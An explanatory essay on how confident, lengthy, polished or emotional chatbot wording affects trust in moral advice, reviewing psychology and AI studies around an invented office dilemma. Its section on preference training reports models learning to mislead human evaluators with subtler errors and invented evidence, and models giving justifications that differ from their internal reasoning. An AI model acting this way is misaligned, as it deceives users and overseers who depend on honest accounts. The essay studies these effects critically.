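The free-feedback results don't fit well with the idea that people prefer confident advisers simply because they find uncertainty unpleasant. In the second weight study, participants rated hesitant advisers who were right almost as highly as confident ones who were right (4.27 against 4.41), and among advisers who were wrong, they preferred the hesitant ones. If participants disliked hesitation in itself, they should have rated hesitant advisers lower in both cases. Such a dislike would mean that admitting doubt always made an adviser less appealing, which would give chatbot companies a commercial reason to avoid it.

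People may also prefer extreme forecasts for a less emotional reason. Sah and colleagues cite Keren and Teigen's suggestion that extreme probabilities make the difference between the options clearer, and so are more useful to someone who has to choose. An answer like "Probably fine, but it depends" may be accurate without helping the clerk decide.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones in areas such as finance and sport. The preference seems to depend on how predictable the situation looks. For example, a person who is certain of the result of a close match probably doesn't understand the sport. Advisers also appeared more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. By this standard, a chatbot that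 is equally sure about everything seems less expert, but only to someone who has seen several of its answers.

In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, people who enjoy thinking hard were, if anything, more drawn to the extreme adviser. Enjoying thought and checking one's first reaction are different traits, so the two findings may be compatible. Together they give little support to the idea that thoughtful people are generally immune to a confident tone.

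Very few experiments compare hedged with certain moral advice. In one exception, Park and colleagues varied how sure a model's moral reasoning sounded and asked people to find errors in it. Pulford and colleagues mention earlier work in which confidence was persuasive on questions with no objectively correct answer, especially among people with little expertise. A hedge could also mean something different in moral advice. Someone who says "I'm not sure" about a person's weight lacks information. Someone who says it about the clerk's case may lack information too, or may see strong reasons on both sides, which is arguably a sign of having thought about it properly.

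### What models know and what people think they know

Researchers can compare how sure a chatbot's text sounds with a measure of how sure the model is, because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, including its own answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, on multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. They showed people each question with the model's written explanation, but not its probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

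People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so readers missed most of the information about errors that the probabilities contained. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

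In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed the stated certainty. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. In signal detection terms, length made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at judging it.

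To test the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's confidence was then closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

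The clerk is better placed than those participants because she knows the company and its customers. A hedge might be enough to make her think the matter through herself. But deciding when the chatbot should hedge is difficult. Matching words to probabilities works for trivia because researchers can check that a model's high-probability answers are usually correct. For a dilemma, the probability shows only how likely the model is to give a particular verdict, and a model could be almost certain to recommend a private word and still leave out the households. The experiments also used models that are now old, and multiple-choice and trivia questions are very different from open-ended advice. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training models on human preferences causes part of the problem, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations.

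### Confidence that nobody expressed

Readers may also see confidence where the text contains no sign of it. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched a person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the robot and the person performed equally well, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. They also rated faster choices as more confident, and speed affected the robot's ratings more than the person's.

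People tend to take longer when they are unsure, so their speed is a reasonable sign of confidence. A chatbot may answer a question about reporting a colleague as quickly as one about a capital city. If the clerk interprets its speed as she would a friend's, she may conclude that her problem is easy. That is an extrapolation, since the participants watched simple choices and did not read advice.

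People again saw extra confidence in machines when the task was to compare the populations of two countries. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face, which is more a matter of interpretation. Moral advice is probably closer to the emotion task, so people may not see extra confidence in a chatbot's moral advice. But participants still took faster answers as more confident in the emotion task. A further experiment traced this extra confidence to beliefs about ability. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When the researchers then made them equally accurate, participants still saw more confidence in the one that had done better earlier. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer many factual questions well might similarly hear more certainty in its moral advice than its wording expresses,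 although none of these experiments tested a move from factual to moral questions.

A small study at Aalborg University in Denmark found that a confident tone can also put people off. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes the study, a master's thesis by Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot. They had 24 people ask a chatbot yes-or-no questions on subjects such as health and physics. The chatbot answered either confidently or with hedges, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants generally found the confident answers more credible and relied on them more often. Some, however, grew suspicious when the chatbot sounded too sure, especially if it couldn't support its claim, and some found "I'm not sure" more honest. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are. The polished billing answer might not make such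 people suspicious anyway, because it gives reasons.

Participants could also look at Google's top search result, and many used it to check the chatbot. They often trusted Google more even when both gave the same answer. If the clerk searched for whether to report a colleague's mistake, she would mostly find other people's opinions, but she might also find the rules on refunding customers who overpaid.

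## Eloquence, structure and irrelevant detail

Each version of the billing answer is four sentences long, but the replies that Henselmans and colleagues collected typically ran to several hundred words, which leaves room for anecdotes, background and learned references as well as reasons. Psychologists have described two effects of such extra material, which people often confuse because the names are alike. The seductive details effect is the finding that people do worse on tests of the main content when interesting but irrelevant material is added to it. The seductive allure effect is the finding that people rate an explanation as better when it includes irrelevant scientific detail. A single irrelevant passage might have both effects, so that a reader understands less but feels better informed.

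### Interesting detail and learning

In 1998, Harp and Mayer added pictures and short anecdotes about the effects of lightning strikes to a lesson on how lightning forms. Students who received the extra material recalled and understood less of the lesson. Garner and colleagues had earlier asked people to read a passage and report its important information. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) reports that 93% of those who read the passage without seductive details (interesting but irrelevant material) reported all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read it with them. Those who had read the details also tended to report some of them as important. Garner's task is closer to the clerk's situation than a memory test is, because she has to decide which considerations matter.

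Few later results are as dramatic. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis by Kripa Sundar and Olusola Adesope of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students. Students who had seductive details did worse overall, and the harm was greater on paper than on screens. According to *Seductive details*, a summary from the Australian Catholic University, it was also greater when students couldn't control the pace. A newer meta-analysis of 177 effects from 50 studies, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), estimates a small average loss of 0.16 standard deviations. It attributes the loss mainly to extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort that material requires but that doesn't help students understand the subject.

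Some experiments find that irrelevant details harm recall but not transfer, which means applying what was learned to a new problem. In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* (2023), people recalled less but did not do significantly worse at transfer. *Cognitive Load and Working Memory in Multimedia Video Podcasts* (2026) also found no difference in transfer, and the difference in recall was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for students' working memory. Details that elaborated on the content did not lower recall.

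Applying these results to moral advice assumes that judging an argument draws on the same limited attention as learning a lesson. Suppose the chatbot opens its answer with a story about a famous accounting scandal. If the story takes up the clerk's attention, she has less left for considering who else the billing error affected. Most of the experiments used sessions of six to twelve minutes. Sundar considers this a weakness for drawing conclusions about classrooms, but someone might spend about that long on a chatbot's answer.

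Other differences weaken the comparison. The clerk has the text in front of her and doesn't need to remember it. Her task resembles transfer, because she has to use what she has read to think of something the answer doesn't mention, and the recent experiments found no significant loss on transfer. The ACU summary also mentions a few studies in which seductive details did no harm to people who knew the subject well or had been warned about irrelevant content, and the clerk knows a lot about billing. On this evidence, an irrelevant story would probably do her judgment little harm through distraction alone.

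### Irrelevant science and satisfying explanations

Deena Weisberg and colleagues first demonstrated the seductive allure effect in 2008. They gave people descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with an explanation to rate from −3 to +3 for how satisfying it was. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge others' knowledge than when they judge their own, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This sounds informative but doesn't help explain why people overestimate.

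The researchers tested 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding the sentence about the brain raised the untrained people's and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test in two ways. Between 2008 and 2022, they gave the curse of knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen. Each student rated one version from −2 to +2, with these averages:

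| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

For these students, the brain sentence made a good explanation seem worse and hardly changed how a bad one seemed. The results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. A single class could therefore have pointed to almost any conclusion.

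Their online experiment used all 18 phenomena and 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. People with less expertise gave higher ratings when explanations included irrelevant neuroscience, an effect that shrank as expertise increased. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on the seven-point scale, a small difference given that the bad explanations explained nothing. Even some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

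Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. It found a mild effect among laypeople, which was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or had people reach a jury verdict. Pictures of brains seem to have much less effect than text about brains. One well-known experiment had found that such pictures made scientific reasoning seem better, but Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect.

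Irrelevant neuroscience might make people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, or it might just make them rate both more highly. The 2008 results suggest that it makes them worse at telling the two apart, because the bad explanations gained most. Väth and colleagues found no evidence that bad explanations gained more than good ones, which looks more like less expert readers giving any explanation some extra credit for mentioning the brain.

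In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 255 people judged which of two explanations was better. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This result fits the view that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones, but it also fits the view that neuroscience helps all explanations equally, since adding it only to the bad one would still close the gap. Similarly, someone comparing a chatbot's ornate but flawed answer with a friend's plain and sound one could fail to prefer the friend's.

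### Length, jargon and labels

In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so people might have preferred them for their length. Weisberg and colleagues tested this with more than 300 students and online workers, using four of the original phenomena. They made a long and a short version of each kind of explanation by adding empty wording to the ones without neuroscience and trimming the ones with it.

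Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, so length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction by about a third as much as a good explanation did. The effect of length is consistent with the trivia experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, in which people trusted longer explanations more without judging them any better. Length also gives chatbots an easy way to seem thorough, but in the replies Henselmans and colleagues studied, it was a poor guide to how strong the grounds were.

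The two routes to persuasion described earlier suggest that irrelevant detail would most affect readers who rely on cues. They may notice only that an answer has many paragraphs, while readers who weigh the reasons can notice when a paragraph adds nothing.

Jargon may matter less than one would expect. In a study of 159 people, Weisberg and colleagues found no difference in ratings between technical terms and simple references to the brain. They mention a 2012 finding by Eriksson that mathematical jargon makes work seem better, so some technical language does impress readers. But Väth and colleagues cite research in which clear, simple language worked better than pompous language. Jargon also makes a text harder to read, and statements seem truer when they are easy to read. A writer can avoid this problem by mentioning an impressive subject in plain words.

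Two findings are more relevant to moral arguments than brain scans are. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found in 2016 that, in several sciences, people prefer explanations with irrelevant "reductive" information, which refers to a more basic level, such as the brain in an explanation of behaviour. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred explanations that listed more causes or gave the phenomenon an empty label. An ethical theory could serve as reductive information, since it offers a more basic principle underneath a particular verdict, or as an empty label, since it can be just a name.

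### From explanations to moral reasons

None of these experiments used moral arguments, and applying them to the clerk's case assumes, among other things, that readers are as impressed by ethical terms as they are by neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and others in which neuroscience raised people's ratings but extra social psychology did not. Neuroscience has the prestige of a laboratory science, which moral philosophy may lack. However, the social psychology may also have seemed less relevant to the phenomena, which would have lowered its ratings.

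Another assumption is that a satisfied reader accepts the conclusion. The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt this, because the effect was weaker on judgments of convincingness than on satisfaction. The clerk might find an answer impressive and still not do what it recommends.

The flaws also differ, since the bad explanations were circular and the billing answer leaves out the households. Readers could catch the circularity from the text alone, although Weisberg and colleagues suggest that people have trouble noticing it. If readers often miss a flaw they can see, they might do worse with an omission, but that is a guess about a different task.

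The hardest problem is deciding which details are irrelevant. Experts can agree that frontal lobe circuitry adds nothing to an explanation of the curse of knowledge, but in ethics a vivid detail is often morally relevant too. If the chatbot mentions that the colleague has a newborn baby, the detail makes him more sympathetic, but it also affects how badly he would suffer if he lost his job. It is misleading because the answer gives no similar detail about the households, one of which may have missed a rent payment because of the overcharge. Removing irrelevant material would not fix this, since every sentence in the answer could be relevant.

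Readers' existing beliefs may matter too. Weisberg and colleagues mention a study by Scurich and Shniderman in which people gave higher ratings to research containing neuroscience only when they already agreed with its conclusions. The study is weak evidence because it had no comparison group without neuroscience, but the clerk who hopes to avoid reporting her colleague could similarly be more impressed by an answer that says she doesn't have to.

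### Emotional wording and fallacies

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* comes closer to the clerk's case, because it used arguments, had language models reword them and asked readers to find flaws. The researchers took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five types: generalising from too few cases, mistaking a sequence of events for a cause, arguing in a circle, appealing to popularity and attacking the person who makes a claim. Four models then wrote 800 emotional versions, each made with one of three methods. Imagery and storytelling added a sentence. The "loaded words" method changed only the wording, so that "people who don't like K-pop are racist" became "people who hate K-pop are racist", for example.

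The researchers had dropped a fourth method, vivid language, because it altered the reasoning in about a quarter of cases in a preliminary test. Across all the methods, the models kept the reasoning intact 89% of the time.

Three people rated each argument. The raters were native English speakers with some higher education, living in the United States or Britain. Before starting, they averaged 3.81 out of 5 on a short quiz about fallacies. For each argument, they named the emotion they felt most strongly, picked one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was.

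The raters' combined verdicts labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and about 86% of the emotional ones. To measure how well readers identified the type of fallacy, the researchers used macro F1. For a single type, F1 combines precision, the share of a reader's labels that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the reader finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

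Suppose readers label 50 arguments as personal attacks, and 30 of them are, out of 40 personal attacks in the set. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average across types, so a type that readers rarely recognise counts as much as one they usually recognise. The originals scored 0.563, and every combination of model and method scored lower, from 0.380 to 0.533. The averages for each method were:

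| Version | Words added | Macro F1 | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n/a | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Imagery | 19.8 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Loaded words | 4.5 | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Storytelling | 24.5 | 0.468 | 0.10 |

The figures for words added come from the preliminary test. Convincingness is in standard deviations from the average.

To test whether extra text alone can hide a fallacy, the researchers compared the number of words added to an argument with the change in F1. F1 tended to fall less when more words were added, with a correlation of 0.619. Their explanation is that an extra sentence leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words go into the reasoning itself and make the fallacy harder to pick out. The averages only partly fit this explanation. Imagery added a lot of words and lowered F1 the least, but storytelling added the most words and had the lowest F1. The correlation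 also rests on about eight data points, because the researchers grouped the arguments in steps of five added words, up to 40.

A more basic limitation is that every argument in the study was fallacious. Without sound arguments, false alarms can't be counted, so the fall from 91% to 86% could mean that readers became worse at telling bad arguments from good ones, or just more reluctant to call an argument fallacious. The larger fall in F1 suggests that readers also mistook one type of fallacy for another more often, since only about five arguments in a hundred moved to "none". But the clerk only needs to notice that something is wrong, and the smaller, more ambiguous result measures that ability.

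There are other reasons for caution. The paper reports no significance test for the main comparison between original and emotional versions. All three raters chose the same fallacy label for only about 28% of arguments, and they gave most of the arguments the lowest score for convincingness. A chatbot's moral advice is usually more plausible than the claim about K-pop, so its flaws are probably harder to find.

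The results for readers' own emotions are harder to interpret because the researchers did not assign emotions to readers. Readers felt an emotion in only about half of cases. Their F1 score for finding flaws was 0.283 when they felt fear, 0.337 when they felt sadness, and 0.437 when they felt nothing. When they felt enjoyment, it was 0.528, which was not significantly better than feeling nothing. They found arguments more convincing when they felt any of these three emotions. The researchers suggest that fear and sadness interfere with finding flaws, while enjoyment makes people more open to an argument without making them less critical. But the causation could also run the other way. Someone who misses the flaw in a sad argument may take it more seriously and feel sadder as a result.

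Loaded words could also change both the tone and the argument of the billing answer. If the chatbot wrote that the clerk should not "betray" her colleague, it would add the premise that reporting him is a betrayal, and betrayal is wrong almost by definition. She would have to notice that the answer gives no argument for that premise. The word "report" leaves open whether she would be betraying him.

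### An answer that looks complete

Chatbots also organise their answers with headings, paragraphs for each side and references to ethical theories. The following answer to the clerk is invented, and its effect on a reader is a hypothesis that an experiment would have to test.

> **The case for reporting.** Your employer relies on accurate records, and honesty gives you a reason to speak up.
>
> **The case for discretion.** Your colleague acted in good faith and has already corrected the tariff. A consequentialist would ask what good a report could do now. A Kantian would ask whether you are using him as an example to others. A virtue ethicist would point to the value of loyalty.
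>
> **On balance.** A private conversation respects all of these considerations.

This answer still leaves out the households, but it looks much more complete than the original. The headings divide the question into two sides with something under each, so a reader may conclude that both sides have been considered fairly. But the case for reporting is weak because it omits the strongest reason, that several hundred customers have lost money. The closing sentence is arguably true of everything on the list, but it doesn't help the clerk see what the list is missing.

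The theories have a similar effect. A consequentialist judges acts by their results for everyone affected, and so would have to consider the refunds. Naming the theory suggests that the refunds have been considered. Kant held that we must not treat people merely as means, and that applies as much to customers whose money the company is keeping without their knowledge. A person of good character, the standard in virtue ethics, might care about fairness to customers as well as loyalty to a colleague. The answer names all three theories but applies them only to the colleague. The names resemble the empty labels that people preferred in explanations. Someone trained in ethics might react as the neuroscience experts did and think less of the answer for using them.

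The same layout could also make the flaw easier to find. In Weisberg and colleagues' study, neuroscience had a weaker effect for one phenomenon than for the others. They suggest this was because the neuroscience was in its own sentence, where readers could more easily see that it was irrelevant. This separation doesn't always prevent the effect. Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in its own sentence throughout their online experiment, and it still raised the ratings of less expert readers. But a clerk who used the headings as a list of whose interests the answer had considered would see that they included her employer and her colleague and left out the people who had paid bills.

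## Why AI text can be polished whatever the quality of its reasoning

A person would have to know three ethical theories and spend time on the draft to write the clerk an answer that used them, with headings. Someone that knowledgeable and patient might well have thought of the households too. When people write, skill and effort tend to improve both the prose and the reasoning, so polish is a fair sign of careful thought. A chatbot can write either the plain answer or the ornate one in seconds, so its polish doesn't show that the argument was made with care.

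### The arithmetic of polish

Like ease of reading, polish is evidence that an argument is sound only if sound arguments have it more often than unsound ones. In a made-up example, half of all arguments are sound. If people polish 70% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, a polished argument has a 70% chance of being sound. If a machine polishes 95% of both, the chance is only 50%.

The chance would still be 0.5 if the machine polished only 60% of its sound arguments and 60% of its unsound ones.

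Most readers now meet both kinds of text, often without knowing which they are reading. The same assumptions give these chances that an argument is sound:

| What the reader meets | Polished argument | Unpolished argument |
|---|---|---|
| Only people's writing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Half people's, half machine's | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Only machine's writing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When human and AI texts are mixed, polished prose is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than before, but plain prose is still nearly as strong evidence of unsound reasoning. This is because people wrote most of the plain texts, and in this example people's plain arguments are usually unsound.

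Polish could still be evidence of sound reasoning if the models that write better also reason better. Suppose readers see equal numbers of answers from two models. The stronger model polishes 95% of its answers and reasons soundly in 80%, while the weaker one polishes 60% and reasons soundly in 40%. Within each model, polished and unpolished answers are equally likely to be sound. A polished answer still has a 65% chance of being sound, compared with 60% for all answers, because it is more likely to come from the stronger model. But a reader who already knows which model she is using learns nothing more from the polish. Polish also stops being evidence of soundness if the weaker model starts polishing 95% of its answers.

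In the data that Henselmans and colleagues collected, models hedged somewhat more when their grounds were weak. Replies with weak grounds contained about 1.3 words like "might" or "could" per hundred, and the others about 0.9. The scoring probably explains part of this difference, because the judges marked a model down when it qualified its claims under questioning.

### How training on preferences can reward style

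One common way to train a chatbot on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This reinforces whatever raised the ratings, so if raters mistook confidence for accuracy, it reinforces confident wording even when the content is wrong.

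*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors affect human ratings of text quality. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models, and another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

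The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative texts. They also thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than texts written without either instruction, although the cautious texts had fewer, partly because they were shorter. Tone made no significant difference to how many contradictions they reported. That is mildly reassuring about flaws a reader can find in the text alone, but the study did not cover omissions.

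The correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. This could mean that raters reward assertive text, or that good answers come across as assertive. The evidence that training on ratings makes models more assertive was preliminary and came from one model. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings.

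Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after training on human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The training led evaluators to approve more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

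We can also estimate from the reported figures which outputs gained the extra approvals. Each extra approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is correct. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the last two columns below can be calculated from the first two. All figures are percentage points of all outputs.

| Task and source of the ratings | Rise in approval | Rise in evaluators' errors | Extra approvals of wrong outputs | Extra approvals of correct outputs |
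|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8 | 1 |
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 15.6 | 11 | −5 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14 | 0 |

For programs, the researchers had no large set of human ratings, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests like those that evaluators tended to write. In all three cases, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. The evaluators had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (their "sensitivity", in signal detection terms), which a greater readiness to approve everything would not explain. They were trying at least as hard, since they used the full three minutes on answers from before and after training and wrote slightly more tests for programs from the trained model.

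Before training, the model often defended a wrong answer badly, for example by arguing for one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its errors about cause and effect were subtler, and its invented evidence was more convincing. This is relevant to moral advice because training had removed some of the flaws that were easiest to see.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A company can do this for questions with known answers, but usually not for a dilemma like the clerk's. The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and none of the tasks was moral. It therefore shows that the problem can happen, but not how large it is in today's chatbots.

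Less direct evidence from 2026 concerns newer models. Henselmans and colleagues compared the kind of argument a model used in its reasoning with the kind it presented to the user. For every model whose reasoning they could examine, the two differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the finished justifications. The researchers suggest that concrete outcomes are easier to defend in a short text, and that the style models use with the public discourages them from listing trade-offs. A chatbot could consider what the company owes its customers and then tell the clerk only that her colleague could get into trouble.

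### Moral language and moral choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models' moral explanations match their choices. They gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem and cases about stolen food and a broken promise. They asked each question in three ways, once directly, once with an instruction to think step by step, and once with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher.

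Other language models then sorted the more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, from other people's expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as human rights at stages 5 and 6. About half of adults typically reason at stage 4 and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

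The dilemma and the instructions made little difference to the stage scores. Average stages ran from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and each model's profile was nearly identical across dilemmas. Two answers can both appeal to universal principles and still use quite different reasoning, so Kasat and colleagues go too far in calling the answers "logically indistinguishable". But the results do show that high-principled language is a poor guide to how a model treated a particular case, and to which model wrote the answer. The smallest model with a stated size, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and the highest-scoring, Qwen3-235B, averaged 6.00.

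For most models, the reasons and the choices broadly agreed. The association between them was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to give stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers placed at stage 3 or 4. An answer might fit this pattern if it appealed to everyone's dignity and then told the clerk to keep quiet for the sake of office harmony. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice, so a mismatch depends on the researchers' view of which choices belong to which stage.

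Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism" and think that preference training causes it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that the judging models had similar training and may favour the same phrases. They say that Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, used a sparser moral vocabulary and had lower stage scores, but their own figures give it an average stage of 5.33, which is higher than GPT-4o's 5.22.

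In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors warned of what they call the facsimile problem, the risk that models imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. A model could give acceptable answers to familiar dilemmas because it has read many similar ones, then fail on a case where the usual words don't fit. UAB, the university where co-author Joshua May works, describes the problem as critical to address before anyone lets a model make decisions such as how to allocate organ transplants.

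Haas and colleagues recommend tests designed to expose imitation, and Henselmans and colleagues' critical questions are one such test. A model that had only copied the form of an argument should struggle when someone challenges a particular step. Most models coped well, and Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis failed for their dilemmas. However, a defence is also text, so a good enough imitator could imitate that too. In other work, Henselmans and colleagues found that the same models' moral verdicts were not structurally coherent when the models acted as agents.

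The models' internal activity is further evidence against pure imitation. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models, comparing versions from before and after the training that makes them follow instructions. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The patterns matched people's labels for the moral content of Reddit posts. They existed before the instruction training, which changed some of them. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern while a model was running, the model's moral judgments shifted in the expected direction.

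So moral concepts affect what these models write, and their moral language is more than a style added by preference training. But a model can have a working concept of fairness and still not apply it to the households.

### The case that models reason better than their scores suggest

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated current models' moral reasoning. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 criteria for each moral dilemma and an automated judge checks how many a model's analysis meets. Even strong models had scored only about 60 to 75%.

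Zhu and Lazar's first objection is that a good answer doesn't mention every relevant consideration. It picks some and organises them into an argument. The philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays, so the comparison was unfair. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, the models covered much more of what the philosophers had listed:

| Model | Essay: criteria met (%) | Checklist: criteria covered (%) |
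|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

The philosophers also missed more than twice as many points from the models' checklists as the models missed from theirs, even though the 100 cases favoured the philosophers. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as steps the person could take. The two sides were about equal on consequences, harms and benefits.

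They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. A criterion might require an answer to be "suitable and humane", or to both name a consideration and explain how it affected the conclusion. MoReBench's instructions were to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% of the criteria that it judged to break this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

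The evidence is strong that the models have the relevant moral knowledge, but weaker that they use it well. If a rewritten criterion no longer requires an answer to show how a consideration affects the conclusion, the answer can meet it just by mentioning the consideration. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so either the small model reasons almost as well or the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists cannot test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the considerations before it. They also point out that nobody had asked people to write the essays, so a score of 60% might be as good as a person would get.

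The clerk asked whether to report her colleague, and the chatbot's answer left out the households affected by the billing error. She would probably get a better result by asking it to list everyone the error affected. The gap between essay and checklist scores suggests that a model can leave out a consideration even when it could have supplied it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both sides of the dispute in *Discerning What Matters*. (Lazar is an author of both papers.) They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to identify what mattered morally in a scenario, weigh it, give reasons, reach a judgment and say what else they would need to know. People without training in philosophy did the same. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one on each task.

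On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five tasks. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario.

The researchers then used 12 new scenarios that had less morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. When converted from the researchers' statistical scale to percentages, the estimates imply that people would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer over the human one on this task about 53% of the time for the published scenarios, but only 41% for the new ones. The models still did well at giving reasons and reaching clear conclusions. Professional philosophers did no better than the other people on any task.

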